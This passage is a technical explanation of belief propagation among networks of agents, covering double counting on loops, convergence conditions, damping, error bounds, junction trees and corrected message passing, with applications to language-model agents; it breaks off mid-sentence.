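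Evidence moves one link per round, so after two rounds an agent has everything from agents up to two links away. The number of rounds needed therefore equals the length of the longest path in the tree, called its diameter, as both Pearl and *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (2023) state. Ten agents in a chain need nine rounds, but ten agents in a star, where nine are linked only to a central one, need two.

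The order of the messages affects the speed but not the final beliefs, and Pearl notes that the processors could even act at random. The order that needs the fewest messages starts at the ends of the tree, works inwards to one chosen agent and then goes back out. It uses one message in each direction on every link, or 2(n − 1) messages for n agents. If agents need a model call to write each message, this order would avoid extra calls for repeated messages.

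### What the exclusion rule prevents

Two linked agents form the smallest tree. Suppose each starts with an independent 70% report and, in every round, adds the other's whole belief to its own.

| Round | Log-odds of each agent | Belief | Reports' worth of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.847 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.695 | 0.845 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.389 | 0.967 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.778 | 0.999 | 8 |

The first round is correct, but after that the agents add their own reports back in, so the total doubles each round although there are still only two observations. With the exclusion rule, each agent sends log-odds of 0.847 in every round, and both stay at a probability of 0.845. Message passing on a tree is therefore exact only if the agents follow the exclusion rule.

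The error grows more slowly, but still grows, if each agent recalculates its belief every round from its own report and the other's latest message. Because the messages are still whole beliefs, each round adds one more report to the total, giving beliefs of 0.845, 0.927 and 0.967. Bouttier and colleagues doubt that people communicate like this, since we tend to tell our friends things we think they don't already know. But an agent that answers a request for its current probability is sending its whole belief.

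In the murder example, Pearl warns against using the updated belief about the killer to update the belief about who last held the weapon, because the updated belief already reflects the fingerprints. The correct message back is the original belief of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.738 that the first suspect last held the weapon. Sending back the updated belief and combining it with the laboratory report would raise this to 0.761 with no new evidence. The error is smaller than in the two-agent example because the evidence weakens each time it passes through the uncertain link.

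The rule requires an agent to send different messages to different neighbours, which is awkward if it can only broadcast. In Pearl's alternative, the sender broadcasts its whole belief and each recipient removes its own contribution. The recipient then has to know which of its messages the sender had already used. If A subtracts an update that B has not yet read, A removes evidence that B's belief did not contain. Carver (2008), in *Efficient Approximate Inference in Distributed Bayesian Networks for MAS-based Sensor Interpretation*, therefore has each agent record the evidence it has actually processed from each link, and divide that evidence out before it replies.

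### What exactness demands

The argument so far assumes, among other things, that each agent has a correct local model and so knows how reliable its evidence is. Suppose A's report is right only 60% of the time, but A treats it as right 70% of the time. The exact posterior in the three-agent chain is then 0.891, but all three agents reach 0.927. B and C cannot correct the mistake because A sends them a number without the grounds for it.

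The messages must also be honest and exact. B is C's only link to A, so any rounding, exaggeration or lie in B's message to A affects C's evidence as well as B's own.

The private evidence must be conditionally independent, which a tree of communication links does not guarantee. Suppose A and C read the same document and B has a separate report. The agents still communicate along a chain, follow the exclusion rule and reach 0.927. But they have only two independent reports, so the exact posterior is 0.845. A correct factor graph would join A's evidence to C's, which would create a loop even though A and C never exchange a message.

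Finally, the network has to stay fixed while the messages travel. Suppose all three agents have reached 0.927, and then B fails and A and C connect directly. If they keep B's old messages and add each other's, every report counts twice and both reach 0.994. If they discard the old messages, they avoid double counting but lose B's report and fall back to 0.845.

### Multiply sectioned Bayesian networks

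An early design for groups of agents, the multiply sectioned Bayesian network, was intended to meet most of these demands in advance. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The multiply sectioned version divides one network into overlapping sections and gives each agent a section. According to *Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks (MSBNs)*, a summary of the method, it began in 1993 as a design for a single agent.

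*On the Role of Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks to Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Xiang and Lesser, 2003) illustrates the multi-agent version with a digital circuit made of five components. Each component has its own agent, which knows how that component works and which signals it shares with its neighbours. In the example, two gates in different components break. Each agent can observe only three or four signals, but after two rounds of communication the agents identify both faulty gates.

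The agents form a tree, and neighbours exchange only their beliefs about the variables they share. If two agents both know a variable, every agent on the path between them must know it too, or evidence about it would stop partway. The two sides of a link must also be conditionally independent given the variables they share. The agents agree beforehand on the prior probabilities of shared variables, and the design assumes they are truthful. Under these conditions, every agent can reach the exact answer while keeping the details of its own component private.

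Xiang and Lesser also prove that a tree is necessary in general if agents exchange only beliefs about shared variables. Suppose one agent knows variables a and b, a second knows a and c, and a third knows b, c and d. The third might learn from d that b and c match. But it can send the first agent only its belief about b, and the second only its belief about c. Both beliefs may still be 50%, so the other agents can't learn from them that b and c match. If every link in a loop concerns the same variables, however, the agents can drop one link without losing information. Agents that are all estimating a single state can therefore always choose a tree.

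The circuit's agents had explicit probability tables, which language-model agents usually lack. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) pairs a language model with a separate factor graph for games in which players try to infer each other's hidden roles. It uses max-product, a version of belief propagation that searches for the most probable combination of values. The graph contains loops, so the result is approximate.

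### What a tree costs

Carver objected that in multiply sectioned networks, evidence may have to pass through several agents that have no use for it, and agents sit idle while messages travel to the centre and back. If processing a message takes time *P* and sending one takes time *M*, a full exchange takes 2*M* + 2*aP* in a star of *a* agents, and 2*dM* + 2*d*(*b* + 1)*P* in a tree of depth *d* where each non-leaf agent has *b* children.

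For example, 13 agents can form a star or a tree of depth 2 with three branches at each step. The star takes 2M + 26P and the tree takes 4M + 16P, so the star is faster if sending a message (M) takes more than five times as long as processing one (P). Carver expects sending to be slower than processing in most sensor networks, often by orders of magnitude. For language-model agents, processing is probably slower, since reading a message takes a model call. A deeper tree may suit them better, at least if the central agent in a star would read its messages one at a time.

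Waiting is a bigger problem if an agent has to act before all the messages arrive. In the three-agent chain, an early belief is at least correct for the reports received so far. In other models, messages also carry background knowledge, which an early belief may lack. In the murder example, if the processor for the weapon's last holder had the laboratory report but not yet the testimony, it would assign the first suspect a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.74. *Robust Probabilistic Inference in Distributed Systems* (2012) judges sum-product message passing inappropriate for sensor networks partly because beliefs are exact only once it has converged.

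A tree is also fragile, because any agent with more than one neighbour is the only connection between its branches. If B fails before sending anything, A and C both stay at 0.70 and neither learns of the other's report. If the central agent in a star fails, all the others lose contact with one another. The same paper describes an architecture in which the surviving agents rebuild the tree after such failures, but this takes extra communication. A spare link between A and C would keep them in contact without rebuilding. But while B was working, the link would also give each report a second route to every agent, and the proof that each report counts only once would no longer apply.

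## What loops do to convergence and accuracy

A spare link between A and C turns the three-agent chain into a triangle, the smallest network with a loop, where a message can return to its sender by another route. The agents can still follow the exclusion rule as if they were on a tree, which engineers call loopy belief propagation. As Murphy, Weiss and Jordan recount in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999), Pearl warned in his 1988 textbook that messages might circulate indefinitely, and that even if they settled, the resulting beliefs would not be the true posteriors. He still recommended the method as an approximation.

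### Three agents in a triangle

Suppose each agent in the triangle has an independent 70% report of yes and the prior is 50:50, so the exact posterior is again 0.927. In round one, each agent sends 0.847 to the other two. Every agent then has all three reports and the correct belief, one round sooner than the agents at the ends of the chain.

In round two, A sends B its own report plus the one it received from C, as the exclusion rule requires. C likewise sends B its own report plus A's. B adds both messages to its own report and counts five reports, because A's and C's have each arrived twice.

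| Round | Log-odds of each message | Reports counted by each agent | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | 3 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 1.695 | 5 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 2.542 | 7 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 3.389 | 9 | 0.9995 |

The messages never stop growing. To settle, a message m would have to satisfy m = 0.847 + m, which no finite number does.

The agents also approach certainty when their reports conflict. If A and B each have a report of yes and C has a report of no, the exact posterior for yes is 0.70. But every three rounds, each agent's log-odds rise by twice the total evidence, so by round nine A is at 0.997 and even C is at 0.986.

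If the evidence cancels out, the beliefs can oscillate instead. Suppose A's report is yes, B's is no and C has none, so the exact posterior is 0.50. All three agents are at 0.50 after round one. In round two, A drops to 0.30 and B rises to 0.70. They swap values in round three, then both return to 0.50 in round four, and the cycle repeats forever.

### The unrolled network

A diagram called a computation tree shows which reports an agent counts repeatedly. To draw it for agent A, start with A, attach its neighbours, then attach each neighbour's neighbours except the one just left, and so on for as many steps as there have been rounds. An agent that can be reached by several routes appears several times. For the triangle after three rounds, the tree is a chain of seven, with the original A in the middle:

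A – C – B – **A** – C – B – A

Tatikonda and Jordan showed in 2002 that an agent's belief after n rounds on a loopy network is the exact posterior for its tree of depth n. The agents therefore calculate correctly, but for the wrong network, in which every copy of A has a separate report. After three rounds A has counted its own report three times, and B's and C's twice each. *Loopy Belief Propagation* (Ihler, Fisher and Willsky, 2005) builds much of its analysis on Tatikonda and Jordan's result.

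The tree also shows that the exclusion rule only stops a message from going straight back to its sender. The message can still return by a longer path.

Overcounting grows much faster when agents have more links. In a triangle, each agent's count rises by two reports a round. If four agents are all linked to one another and share a state, each counts 4 reports after the first round, 10 after the second and 22 after the third. With ten agents, the count goes from 10 to 82 in the second round. Agents in such a fully linked group should stop after one round, when each has every report exactly once.

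Stopping early does not always work. In a ring of four agents, each agent has counted three reports after one round and five after two, because the opposite agent's report arrives from both sides. If all four reports are yes, the exact posterior is 0.967, but the agents' beliefs go from 0.927 after one round to 0.986 after two.

### Separate but related states

Until now the agents have shared one state, so evidence has passed along every link at full strength. Suppose instead that each agent watches a different machine and that the machines tend to fail together. Each link has a factor, also called a pairwise potential, of 0.9 if the two machines are in the same condition and 0.1 if they differ. Each agent has a report that, on its own, makes it 70% likely that the agent's machine is faulty.

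The exact posterior takes account of all eight combinations of conditions. Multiplying the three link factors by the three report likelihoods gives each combination a weight:

- all three faulty: 0.9³ × 0.7³ = 0.2500
- none faulty: 0.9³ × 0.3³ = 0.0197
- two faulty, in each of three ways: 0.9 × 0.1² × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.0013
- one faulty, in each of three ways: 0.9 × 0.1² × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.0006

The weights sum to 0.2754, and the combinations in which A's machine is faulty contribute 0.2533. Dividing gives an exact posterior of 0.920.

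For belief propagation it is easiest to work with odds. If the sender's own report and the message from the third agent together give odds of r, the message it sends has odds of

M = (0.9r + 0.1) / (0.1r + 0.9)

In the first round r is 7/3, so M is 1.94. Each agent multiplies its own odds of 7/3 by two such messages and gets odds of 8.79, a belief of 0.898. Over the next three rounds the belief rises to 0.957, 0.975 and 0.981.

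This time the messages settle. Once they stop changing, r equals 7M/3, and substituting this into the formula gives 7M² − 36M − 3 = 0. The positive solution is M = 5.22. The final odds are 7/3 × 5.22², or about 63.7, so the agents converge on a belief of 0.985, which is far too confident.

The growth stops because each link weakens the evidence that passes through it. No message can exceed odds of 9 to 1, however sure its sender is, and a report that has gone around the triangle several times adds almost nothing. The strength of the links determines how much the loop distorts the belief.

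| Factor for agreement | Exact posterior | Loopy belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| 0.75 | 0.870 | 0.897 |
| 0.90 | 0.920 | 0.985 |
| 0.99 | 0.927 | 0.9999 |

The error is negligible when the links are weak. As the factor approaches 1, the machines effectively share a single state and the belief approaches certainty, as in the first triangle. Agents that pool evidence about one question are at this extreme, where the error is largest.

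### Whether a fixed point exists

A fixed point is a set of messages that the update rule leaves unchanged. Even if one exists, the agents may never reach it, and if they do, the resulting beliefs may be inaccurate.

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss explained what the fixed points are with a quantity from physics, the Bethe free energy. An ordinary free energy scores any candidate probability distribution against the product of all the factors, and the exact posterior has the lowest score. Calculating it means summing over every combination of states. The Bethe version needs only a belief bᵢ for each agent's state and a joint belief bᵢⱼ for each linked pair:

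F = Σ over links of [Σ bᵢⱼ ln(bᵢⱼ / (ψᵢⱼ φᵢ φⱼ))] − Σ over agents of (nᵢ − 1) [Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / φᵢ)]

Here ψᵢⱼ is the link's factor, φᵢ is the factor for agent i's own evidence and nᵢ is the number of its neighbours. The inner sums run over the possible states, and each joint belief must be consistent with the two single-agent beliefs. The first sum includes agent i once per link, so the second removes the nᵢ − 1 extra copies. Corrected Bayesian pooling removes extra copies of the prior for the same reason.

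On a tree this correction is exact, and the Bethe free energy equals the ordinary one. On a network with loops the correction is only approximate. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss showed that the fixed points of belief propagation are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, where a small permitted change in the beliefs makes no first-order difference to its value. Loopy belief propagation therefore searches for an optimum of an approximate free energy, and the quality of that approximation limits how accurate its beliefs can be.

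If every factor is strictly positive, a fixed point always exists. But Mooij and Kappen note in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm* that it may be unstable, so that messages starting near it move away. When agents share one state, the factor for disagreement is zero, so the guarantee of a fixed point doesn't apply. This is why the first triangle could have no fixed point short of certainty.

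### Whether the messages reach a unique fixed point

A network can have several fixed points, and the opening messages then determine where the agents end up. Suppose four agents watch four related machines, all six links have the 0.9 and 0.1 factors, and every agent has a report of "faulty" that is only 60% reliable. The exact posterior probability of a fault is 0.834 for each machine. If the agents start with neutral messages, they all settle at 0.999. If every opening message instead gives a 30% probability of a fault, they settle at 0.004, even though all four reports are evidence of a fault. An early rumour could similarly mislead a group that never resets its messages.

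Researchers have looked for conditions that exclude such cases. Most of their proofs show that the update is a contraction, which means that each round brings any two sets of messages closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The messages then converge to the same fixed point from any starting point. *Loopy Belief Propagation, Bethe Free Energy and Graph Zeta Function* (2011) points out that this is a stronger property than having a unique fixed point, since the messages might never reach a fixed point even if only one exists.

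The condition that Ihler and colleagues derived uses the strength of each link. Let R be a link's largest factor divided by its smallest, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the examples. Convergence to a unique fixed point is certain if, for every agent and every neighbour it writes to,

sum of (R − 1)/(R + 1) over the agent's other neighbours < 1

Each link in the examples contributes 0.8. An agent in the triangle has one other neighbour, so the sum is 0.8 and the messages must converge. An agent in the group of four has two, so the sum is 1.6 and convergence is not guaranteed. An agreement factor below 0.75 would guarantee it.

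An earlier condition from Tatikonda and Jordan requires the sum of ½ ln R over all of an agent's neighbours to be below 1. For the triangle this sum is 2.20, so the condition cannot confirm that the triangle converges, although it does. Ihler and colleagues compared the tests on three symmetrical example networks with no evidence, where 0.5 is the right belief but becomes unstable once the links are strong enough. The instability began at agreement factors of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.88, all of which their own method predicted. Tatikonda and Jordan's condition guaranteed convergence only up to 0.62 on each network, and a condition that Heskes derived from the Bethe free energy guaranteed it only up to 0.55, 0.58 and 0.65.

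Mooij and Kappen improved on conditions of this kind by examining several rounds at once. They build a matrix of how strongly each message can affect each message in the next round and calculate its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If this is below 1, the messages converge. This condition allows a strong link if every loop through it also contains weak ones. On a tree the spectral radius is always zero, which is consistent with belief propagation converging on trees however strong the links are.

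Mooij and Kappen's basic condition ignores the agents' private evidence, so it has to hold even for the least favourable evidence. Strong evidence often helps messages converge in practice, and they derived a second, less demanding condition that takes it into account. In the group of four, raising the reports from 60% to 70% removes the false fixed point at the low end.

None of these conditions helps when agents share one state. A link between two such agents has an infinite R and contributes a full 1 to Ihler and colleagues' sum, so even a single loop fails the test. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. The triangle of machines passes it but settles at 0.985 instead of the correct 0.920.

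### How accurate a fixed point is

For a network with a single loop, Weiss, in *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops* (2000), derived an exact relation between the loopy beliefs and the true ones. For an agent in the loop with a yes-or-no state, it can take this form:

exact posterior − 0.5 = (loopy belief − 0.5) × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

We can find ρ by letting the messages converge, slightly changing the log-odds of one, and measuring what fraction of the change remains after one trip round the loop. In the triangle with factors of 0.9, each link passes on about 42% of a small change, so ρ is 0.416³, or 0.072. The loopy belief is 0.985, which is 0.485 above one half. Multiplying this excess by 0.928/1.072 reduces it to 0.420, which gives the exact posterior of 0.920.

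Because ρ lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier is always positive, so the loopy belief is on the correct side of 0.5. An agent that only needs to know which answer is more probable for its own state will get it right, even though the probability it computes is wrong. The faster a disturbance dies out, the closer ρ is to zero and the smaller the error.

A negative ρ makes the agents underconfident. Suppose A's and C's machines tend to be in opposite conditions, with factors of 0.1 for agreement and 0.9 for disagreement, while the other two links are unchanged. With three 70% reports of a fault, B settles at 0.629, although its exact posterior is 0.805. This happens because a report of a fault that goes round the loop returns as evidence against a fault. Double counting therefore can reduce confidence, although it exaggerates confidence when all the agents are estimating the same thing.

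Weiss's relation covers a single loop whose links are not completely rigid. *Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) covers any number of loops, but only for Gaussian models, in which the states are quantities with jointly normal distributions. If belief propagation converges in such a model, every agent's mean is exactly right, but the variances are generally wrong.

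Suppose three agents measure three related quantities, each with an error variance of 2.5, and each link models the difference between two quantities as having mean zero and variance 10/3. If the readings are 10, 10 and 23, loopy belief propagation gives the correct estimates of 13, 13 and 17, but it gives each a variance of 1.25 instead of the exact 1.35.

The computation tree explains why loops can leave the means correct but distort the variances. Each agent's mean has to balance its own reading against its neighbours' means. Away from the tree's outer edge, every copy of an agent has the same reading and the same neighbours as the original, so the same means also satisfy this balance in the tree. The variance, however, depends on the total evidence, and the tree's extra copies count the same readings more than once. A group of agents could therefore produce good point estimates of, say,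 a firm's revenue but state intervals that are too narrow.

### Experiments on four networks

In the late 1990s, there was little theory about how loopy belief propagation behaves in larger networks with yes-or-no or other discrete states. But decoders for turbo codes, which correct errors in transmitted data almost as well as is theoretically possible, turned out to be running it. Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether it also worked well outside decoding.

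"Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference: An Empirical Study" compared the beliefs from loopy propagation with exact posteriors on two invented networks and two real ones, all with many loops. PYRAMID had several layers of yes-or-no variables, with observations only at the bottom, as in image analysis. Medical experts built ALARM to monitor patients in intensive care. QMR-DT linked about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings such as symptoms, and toyQMR was a small random imitation of it. All the nodes updated at once, and the messages counted as converged when no belief changed by more than 0.0001 between rounds.

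| Network | Outcome | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | always converged | 10.2 |
| toyQMR | always converged | 8.65 |
| ALARM | always converged | 14.55 |
| QMR-DT | oscillated in all four cases | – |

Where the messages converged, the loopy beliefs were close to the exact ones. For comparison, the researchers also ran a sampling method on ALARM. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the exact posteriors at 200 samples and improved considerably at 1,000. The loopy beliefs were accurate despite many small loops, which is surprising because short loops normally do more harm than long ones. In *Belief propagation for networks with loops*, Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) note that long loops introduce smaller correlations than short ones, and their method corrects for the short ones.

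On QMR-DT, nearly every belief oscillated between two quite different values. The researchers could test only four patients, because exact calculation requires too much computation when a patient has many positive findings. They suspected that the prior probabilities were the cause, since a typical disease in QMR-DT has a prior of about one in a thousand, whereas toyQMR's priors had been drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Giving toyQMR small priors made it oscillate too. Giving QMR-DT random priors made all four cases converge to good approximations, so the network's size alone had not caused the oscillation. Small link weights could also cause oscillation.

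They then tested whether unlikely evidence caused the oscillations. With rare diseases and weak links, a patient with many positive findings is very unlikely. But when they gave PYRAMID evidence that was unlikely under its own probabilities, 98 of 100 runs still converged, and the other two converged under a slightly looser threshold. The experiments did not fully explain the oscillations.

### What damping can do

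Murphy and colleagues found that trying to fix an oscillation by averaging its two values gave very poor results, because the exact posterior was seldom near the midpoint and sometimes lay outside the interval between them.

They also tried damping, which they called momentum. Each agent replaces its new message with a mixture of the new one and its previous one:

message used = (1 − μ) × new message + μ × previous message

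Damping averages successive messages from the same sender, whereas opinion-averaging rules combine the opinions of different agents. Damping cannot create a new fixed point, because any fixed point of the damped rule is also a fixed point of the original rule, but it can make an existing one easier to reach.

With damping at μ = 0.1, three of the four QMR-DT cases converged, usually within 10 to 15 rounds, and the fourth kept oscillating. But some of the beliefs in the converged cases were badly wrong. On the networks that had converged without damping, adding it did not change the answers. These results fit the folklore, reported by Mooij and Kappen, that failure to converge is often a sign of a poor Bethe approximation, so forcing convergence tends to produce poor beliefs.

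Damping corrects only one of the two triangles with a shared state. In the triangle where A's yes and B's no cancelled out, mixing old and new log-odds equally makes the swings die away, and every agent settles at the exact posterior of 0.50. In the triangle with three reports of yes, the same mixing only halves the speed at which confidence grows. The agents pass through the correct 0.927 in round two instead of round one and continue towards certainty.

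Murphy and colleagues suggested checking for oscillation after a few rounds to decide whether the method suits a given problem. This would catch cases like QMR-DT but miss the runaway triangle, whose beliefs are so close to 1 by round six that they change by less than 0.0001 and pass the convergence test. Monitoring the log-odds is safer because they keep rising by 1.695 every round.

### Errors in the messages

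All these results assume that agents send exactly the messages the rule prescribes, but language-model agents round their probabilities, misjudge their evidence and sometimes skip an update. In a network with loops, each error can return to the agent that made it, so even a small one could in principle grow without limit.

Ihler and colleagues worked out when message errors stay bounded. They measure an error by its dynamic range, which for a yes-or-no state is half the error in log-odds. When an agent combines several messages, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. When the result passes through a link, the error shrinks. A small error is multiplied by at most (R − 1)/(R + 1), the same quantity as in the convergence condition. The link also limits how large the relayed error can be. With factors of 0.9 and 0.1, the relayed odds always lie between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, so the error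 in log-odds cannot exceed 4.39.

Suppose every message in the triangle of machines picks up a fresh error of up to 0.1 in log-odds. Rounding a probability to the nearest 5% can cause an error of this size near one half, and of about 0.3 near 90%. The accumulated error x in a message then satisfies x ≤ 0.8x + 0.1, which limits it to 0.5. An agent receives two messages, so its log-odds can be off by at most 1. Its belief will be between 0.959 and 0.994, compared with 0.985 without the errors.

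The limit overstates the error, because near this fixed point each link passes on only 42% of a small error, so the true range is closer to 0.978 to 0.989. With a shared state there is no limit, because the links pass on errors undiminished. If every message is off by 0.1 in the same direction, each agent's log-odds gain another 0.2 of error every round.

Ihler and colleagues tested their bound on five-by-five grids of yes-or-no variables at two link strengths, equivalent to agreement factors of about 0.56 and 0.73. At each strength they ran 200 random trials, rounding every message for 100 rounds. In half the trials all the links favoured agreement, and in the other half the links were a mixture. The errors stayed below the strict bound, usually by a wide margin. A second estimate, which treats the rounding errors as uncorrelated so that they partly cancel, was much closer to the actual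 errors and almost never underestimated them.

That second estimate is less suitable for language models. Rounding errors in a numerical program are nearly independent, but agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, which add up instead of cancelling. The strict bound is therefore safer to use for language models.

The same analysis covers an agent that saves effort by not sending an update when its message has hardly changed, which leaves the recipient using a slightly wrong message. It also covers errors in the agents' assumptions about how strongly their states are related. In one example network, knowing the agreement factor to only two decimal places, as 0.65, meant a belief could be wrong by a factor of 1.43. Knowing it to three decimal places reduced this to 1.04. Designers of language-model systems rarely know such numbers even to one decimal place.

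These bounds measure the distance from the beliefs that error-free loopy messages would have produced. Unless the graph is a tree, those beliefs are themselves wrong, and the bounds don't include that error. *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation* (2012) uses the same error measure to tackle the harder problem of bounding how far loopy beliefs can be from the exact posteriors.

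## Correcting for loops, in theory and in language-model systems

One remedy for double counting in a loopy network is to group the agents that form a loop and pass messages between groups. Another is to keep passing messages between single agents but subtract the repeated part from them.

### Junction trees

Suppose four agents form a ring, A–B–C–D–A, with the same 70% fault reports and 0.9 and 0.1 link factors as the triangle of machines. Loopy belief propagation again settles at 0.985, but the exact posterior is 0.956. A junction tree gets the exact answer in four steps:

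1. Add links until every loop of four or more agents has a shortcut across it. Here one link between A and C is enough. Its factor is 1 for every combination, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.
2. Make a cluster of each largest set of agents that all have links to one another. This gives {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}.
3. Join the clusters into a tree, so that an agent in two clusters also belongs to every cluster on the path between them.
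4. Give each factor to one cluster and run belief propagation between clusters. Each message is a table covering every combination of the states that the two clusters share.

In the ring, the second cluster sums over D's possible states and sends four numbers about A and C: 0.570 if both machines are faulty, 0.090 if only A's is, 0.090 if only C's is, and 0.250 if neither is. B's side contributes an identical table. Multiplying the two tables by A's and C's own evidence gives weights of 0.1592, 0.0017, 0.0017 and 0.0056, in the same order, so the probability that A's machine is faulty is 0.1609/0.1682, or 0.956. The message preserves the connection between A's state and C's, which would be lost if the cluster sent a separate belief about each.

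The computation a junction tree requires depends on its largest cluster. A cluster of w yes-or-no states needs a table with 2ʷ entries. A ring of any length needs clusters of only three agents, but 30 agents who are all linked to one another form a single cluster, whose table has over a billion entries. Bouttier and colleagues could therefore use a junction tree to check their results on networks of 10 agents, but not on larger ones. The method also requires someone to know the whole network and every link factor.

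### Groups and neighbourhoods

Generalised belief propagation, which Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss developed, also passes messages between groups but lets the groups form loops. The designer chooses overlapping groups, called regions, and gives each a count, so that the counts of all the regions containing a given agent or link add up to 1. In a three-by-three grid, the natural regions are the four small squares, with a count of 1 each. Each of the four inner links belongs to two squares, so it gets a count of −1. The central agent belongs to four squares and four inner links, whose counts add up to 0, so it gets a count of 1. The Bethe free energy uses the same counting rule with linked pairs as its largest regions.

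The method correctly handles loops inside a region, but a loop that spans several regions still causes errors. In the grid, the eight outer agents form such a loop. Larger regions would contain more loops, but the computation grows exponentially with their size. Kirkley and colleagues cite a source that calls choosing regions "more of an art than a science".

Their own method replaces this choice with a rule. Agent i's neighbourhood contains i, its neighbours and its links, plus everything on paths of length r or less between those neighbours. Setting r to 0 gives ordinary belief propagation, setting it to 1 adds triangles, and setting it to 2 adds loops of four. The message q(i←j) is the belief that j would have if the links inside i's neighbourhood did not exist. Agent i's belief is then

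bᵢ ∝ sum, over the states of the other agents in the neighbourhood, of (i's own evidence × the link factors inside it × the product of the messages q(i←j))

In the triangle with r = 1, the neighbourhood is the whole network. Removing the neighbourhood's links leaves B and C with only their own reports, so their messages are 0.70 each. A sums over the combinations of states and gets the exact value, 0.920. The ring of four needs r = 2, because r = 1 misses its only loop.

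More generally, the method is exact if the network has no primitive cycles longer than r + 2. A cycle through an agent is primitive if at least one of its links is not on any shorter cycle through that agent. Each agent needs a map of its neighbourhood and the factors inside it, and the sum has 2^n terms for a neighbourhood of size n. Kirkley and colleagues found direct calculation workable for agents with up to about 20 links. For larger neighbourhoods, they estimated the sum by random sampling.

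They tested the method on the Ising model, in which linked yes-or-no variables tend to agree. On an artificial network with 9,447 nodes and few long loops, r = 1 gave most of the improvement over ordinary belief propagation. With r = 2, the method ran about 100 times faster than simulating the whole network. On a map of an electric power grid, which has longer loops, the method needed r = 3 or 4 to come close to the simulation. If every agent is linked to every other, even r = 1 puts the whole network in each neighbourhood, so the method saves no computation.

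### Subtracting the repeats

Circular belief propagation keeps the one-to-one messages but adds two kinds of correction. As Bouttier and colleagues define it, agent j sends agent i

M(j→i) = f(Bⱼ − αᵢⱼ M(i→j))

and agent i's belief is

Bᵢ = κᵢ × (sum of incoming messages + private evidence)

Beliefs, messages and evidence are on a log-odds scale, and f describes how an uncertain link weakens a message. Setting α and κ to 1 gives ordinary belief propagation. An α above 1 subtracts more than the recipient's last message, because part of what the recipient said has also reached the sender through other agents. If the gain κ is below 1, it scales down a belief whose inputs repeat one another.

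In the triangle of machines, a gain of about 0.83 (with α left at 1) produces the exact posterior when there are three reports of a fault. The table shows the effect of the same gain after C's report changes to "no fault".

| Case | Exact posterior | Ordinary loopy belief | Belief with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fault reports | 0.920 | 0.985 | 0.920 |
| C's report changed: A and B | 0.700 | 0.892 | 0.719 |
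| C's report changed: C | 0.678 | 0.848 | 0.660 |

In the second case, the gain removes most of the error but not all of it, because the right correction depends on the evidence as well as the network.

Bouttier and colleagues learned the corrections in two ways. In networks of 10 agents, they chose the values that brought beliefs closest to the exact posteriors in 300 practice cases. For larger networks, they devised a rule that doesn't need the exact posteriors. The agents practise on 2,000 sets of random evidence that favours neither answer. On a tree, messages in opposite directions along a link would then be uncorrelated, so any correlation must come from loops. The rule raises α when what an agent is about to send resembles what it has just received over the same link. It lowers κ when the square of the belief exceeds the sum of the squares of its inputs, which suggests that the inputs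 tend to favour the same answer. On a tree, both corrections stay at 1.

In the 10-agent networks, ordinary belief propagation pushed beliefs towards 0 or 1, and did so more strongly as the researchers added links. Circular belief propagation matched the exact posteriors very closely after the first kind of training and fairly closely after the second.

The next test used 200 agents whose private evidence was noise, typically supporting a belief of about 45% or 55%. Each agent had many links, but they were weak, with agreement factors between 0.50 and 0.67. Under ordinary belief propagation, most agents ended up at least 99% confident. Sometimes they all adopted the same answer, and sometimes they split into two camps equally sure of opposite answers. Confidence grew almost in proportion to the number of links per agent, and the splits were worst in tightly knit clusters with few outside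 links. With the corrections, beliefs stayed close to 50% and were never stronger than all the private evidence combined would justify.

Setting every gain to zero would also produce moderate beliefs, so the researchers tested whether agents reached the right answer when between 1% and 10% of them received evidence that leaned towards one answer. In a network with many long-range links, ordinary and corrected belief propagation led about equally many agents to the right answer. With fewer such links, the corrected method did better because very confident agents no longer blocked information from further away. As more evidence arrived, agents that were still wrong became less confident with the corrections, but stayed just as confident without them.

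The results were similar on a Facebook network of 3,959 people with 84,243 connections and a Twitter network of 81,306 people with 1.34 million connections. Both tests used the real links but simulated the people. The best-connected nodes became the most overconfident under ordinary belief propagation, and training gave them the strongest corrections. Nobody can calculate the exact posteriors for networks of this size, so it is unknown whether the corrected beliefs were too cautious.

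The corrections work only for the network they were learned on, so a group of AI agents that changes its links would have to train again. They also account only for repetition that the links create. The training evidence is independent across agents, so training can't reveal that two agents rely on the same document. A junction tree can handle a shared document if someone knows about it and adds it to the graph as a variable.

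### Answer probabilities in a factor graph

*From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026) uses message passing to combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model processes the question once, and a program reads the probability the model gives each option. If the models all agree and are confident, the program combines their answers immediately. Otherwise, it builds a factor graph in which each model is a variable node connected to several check nodes. A check node sends each model a weighted average of the other models' beliefs. The check nodes differ only in their weights, which may reflect, for example, a model's past accuracy in the subject or the gap between its two highest probabilities.

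The system is meant to prevent what Mehrabi and colleagues call anchor corruption, in which weak models drag down the strongest one, the anchor. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 74.4% of the time, so the group would do better following the strong model. In this example, voting would hurt whenever the two weaker models were each less than 66.7% accurate.

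The remedy is asymmetric damping. In each round, model i updates its belief by the rule

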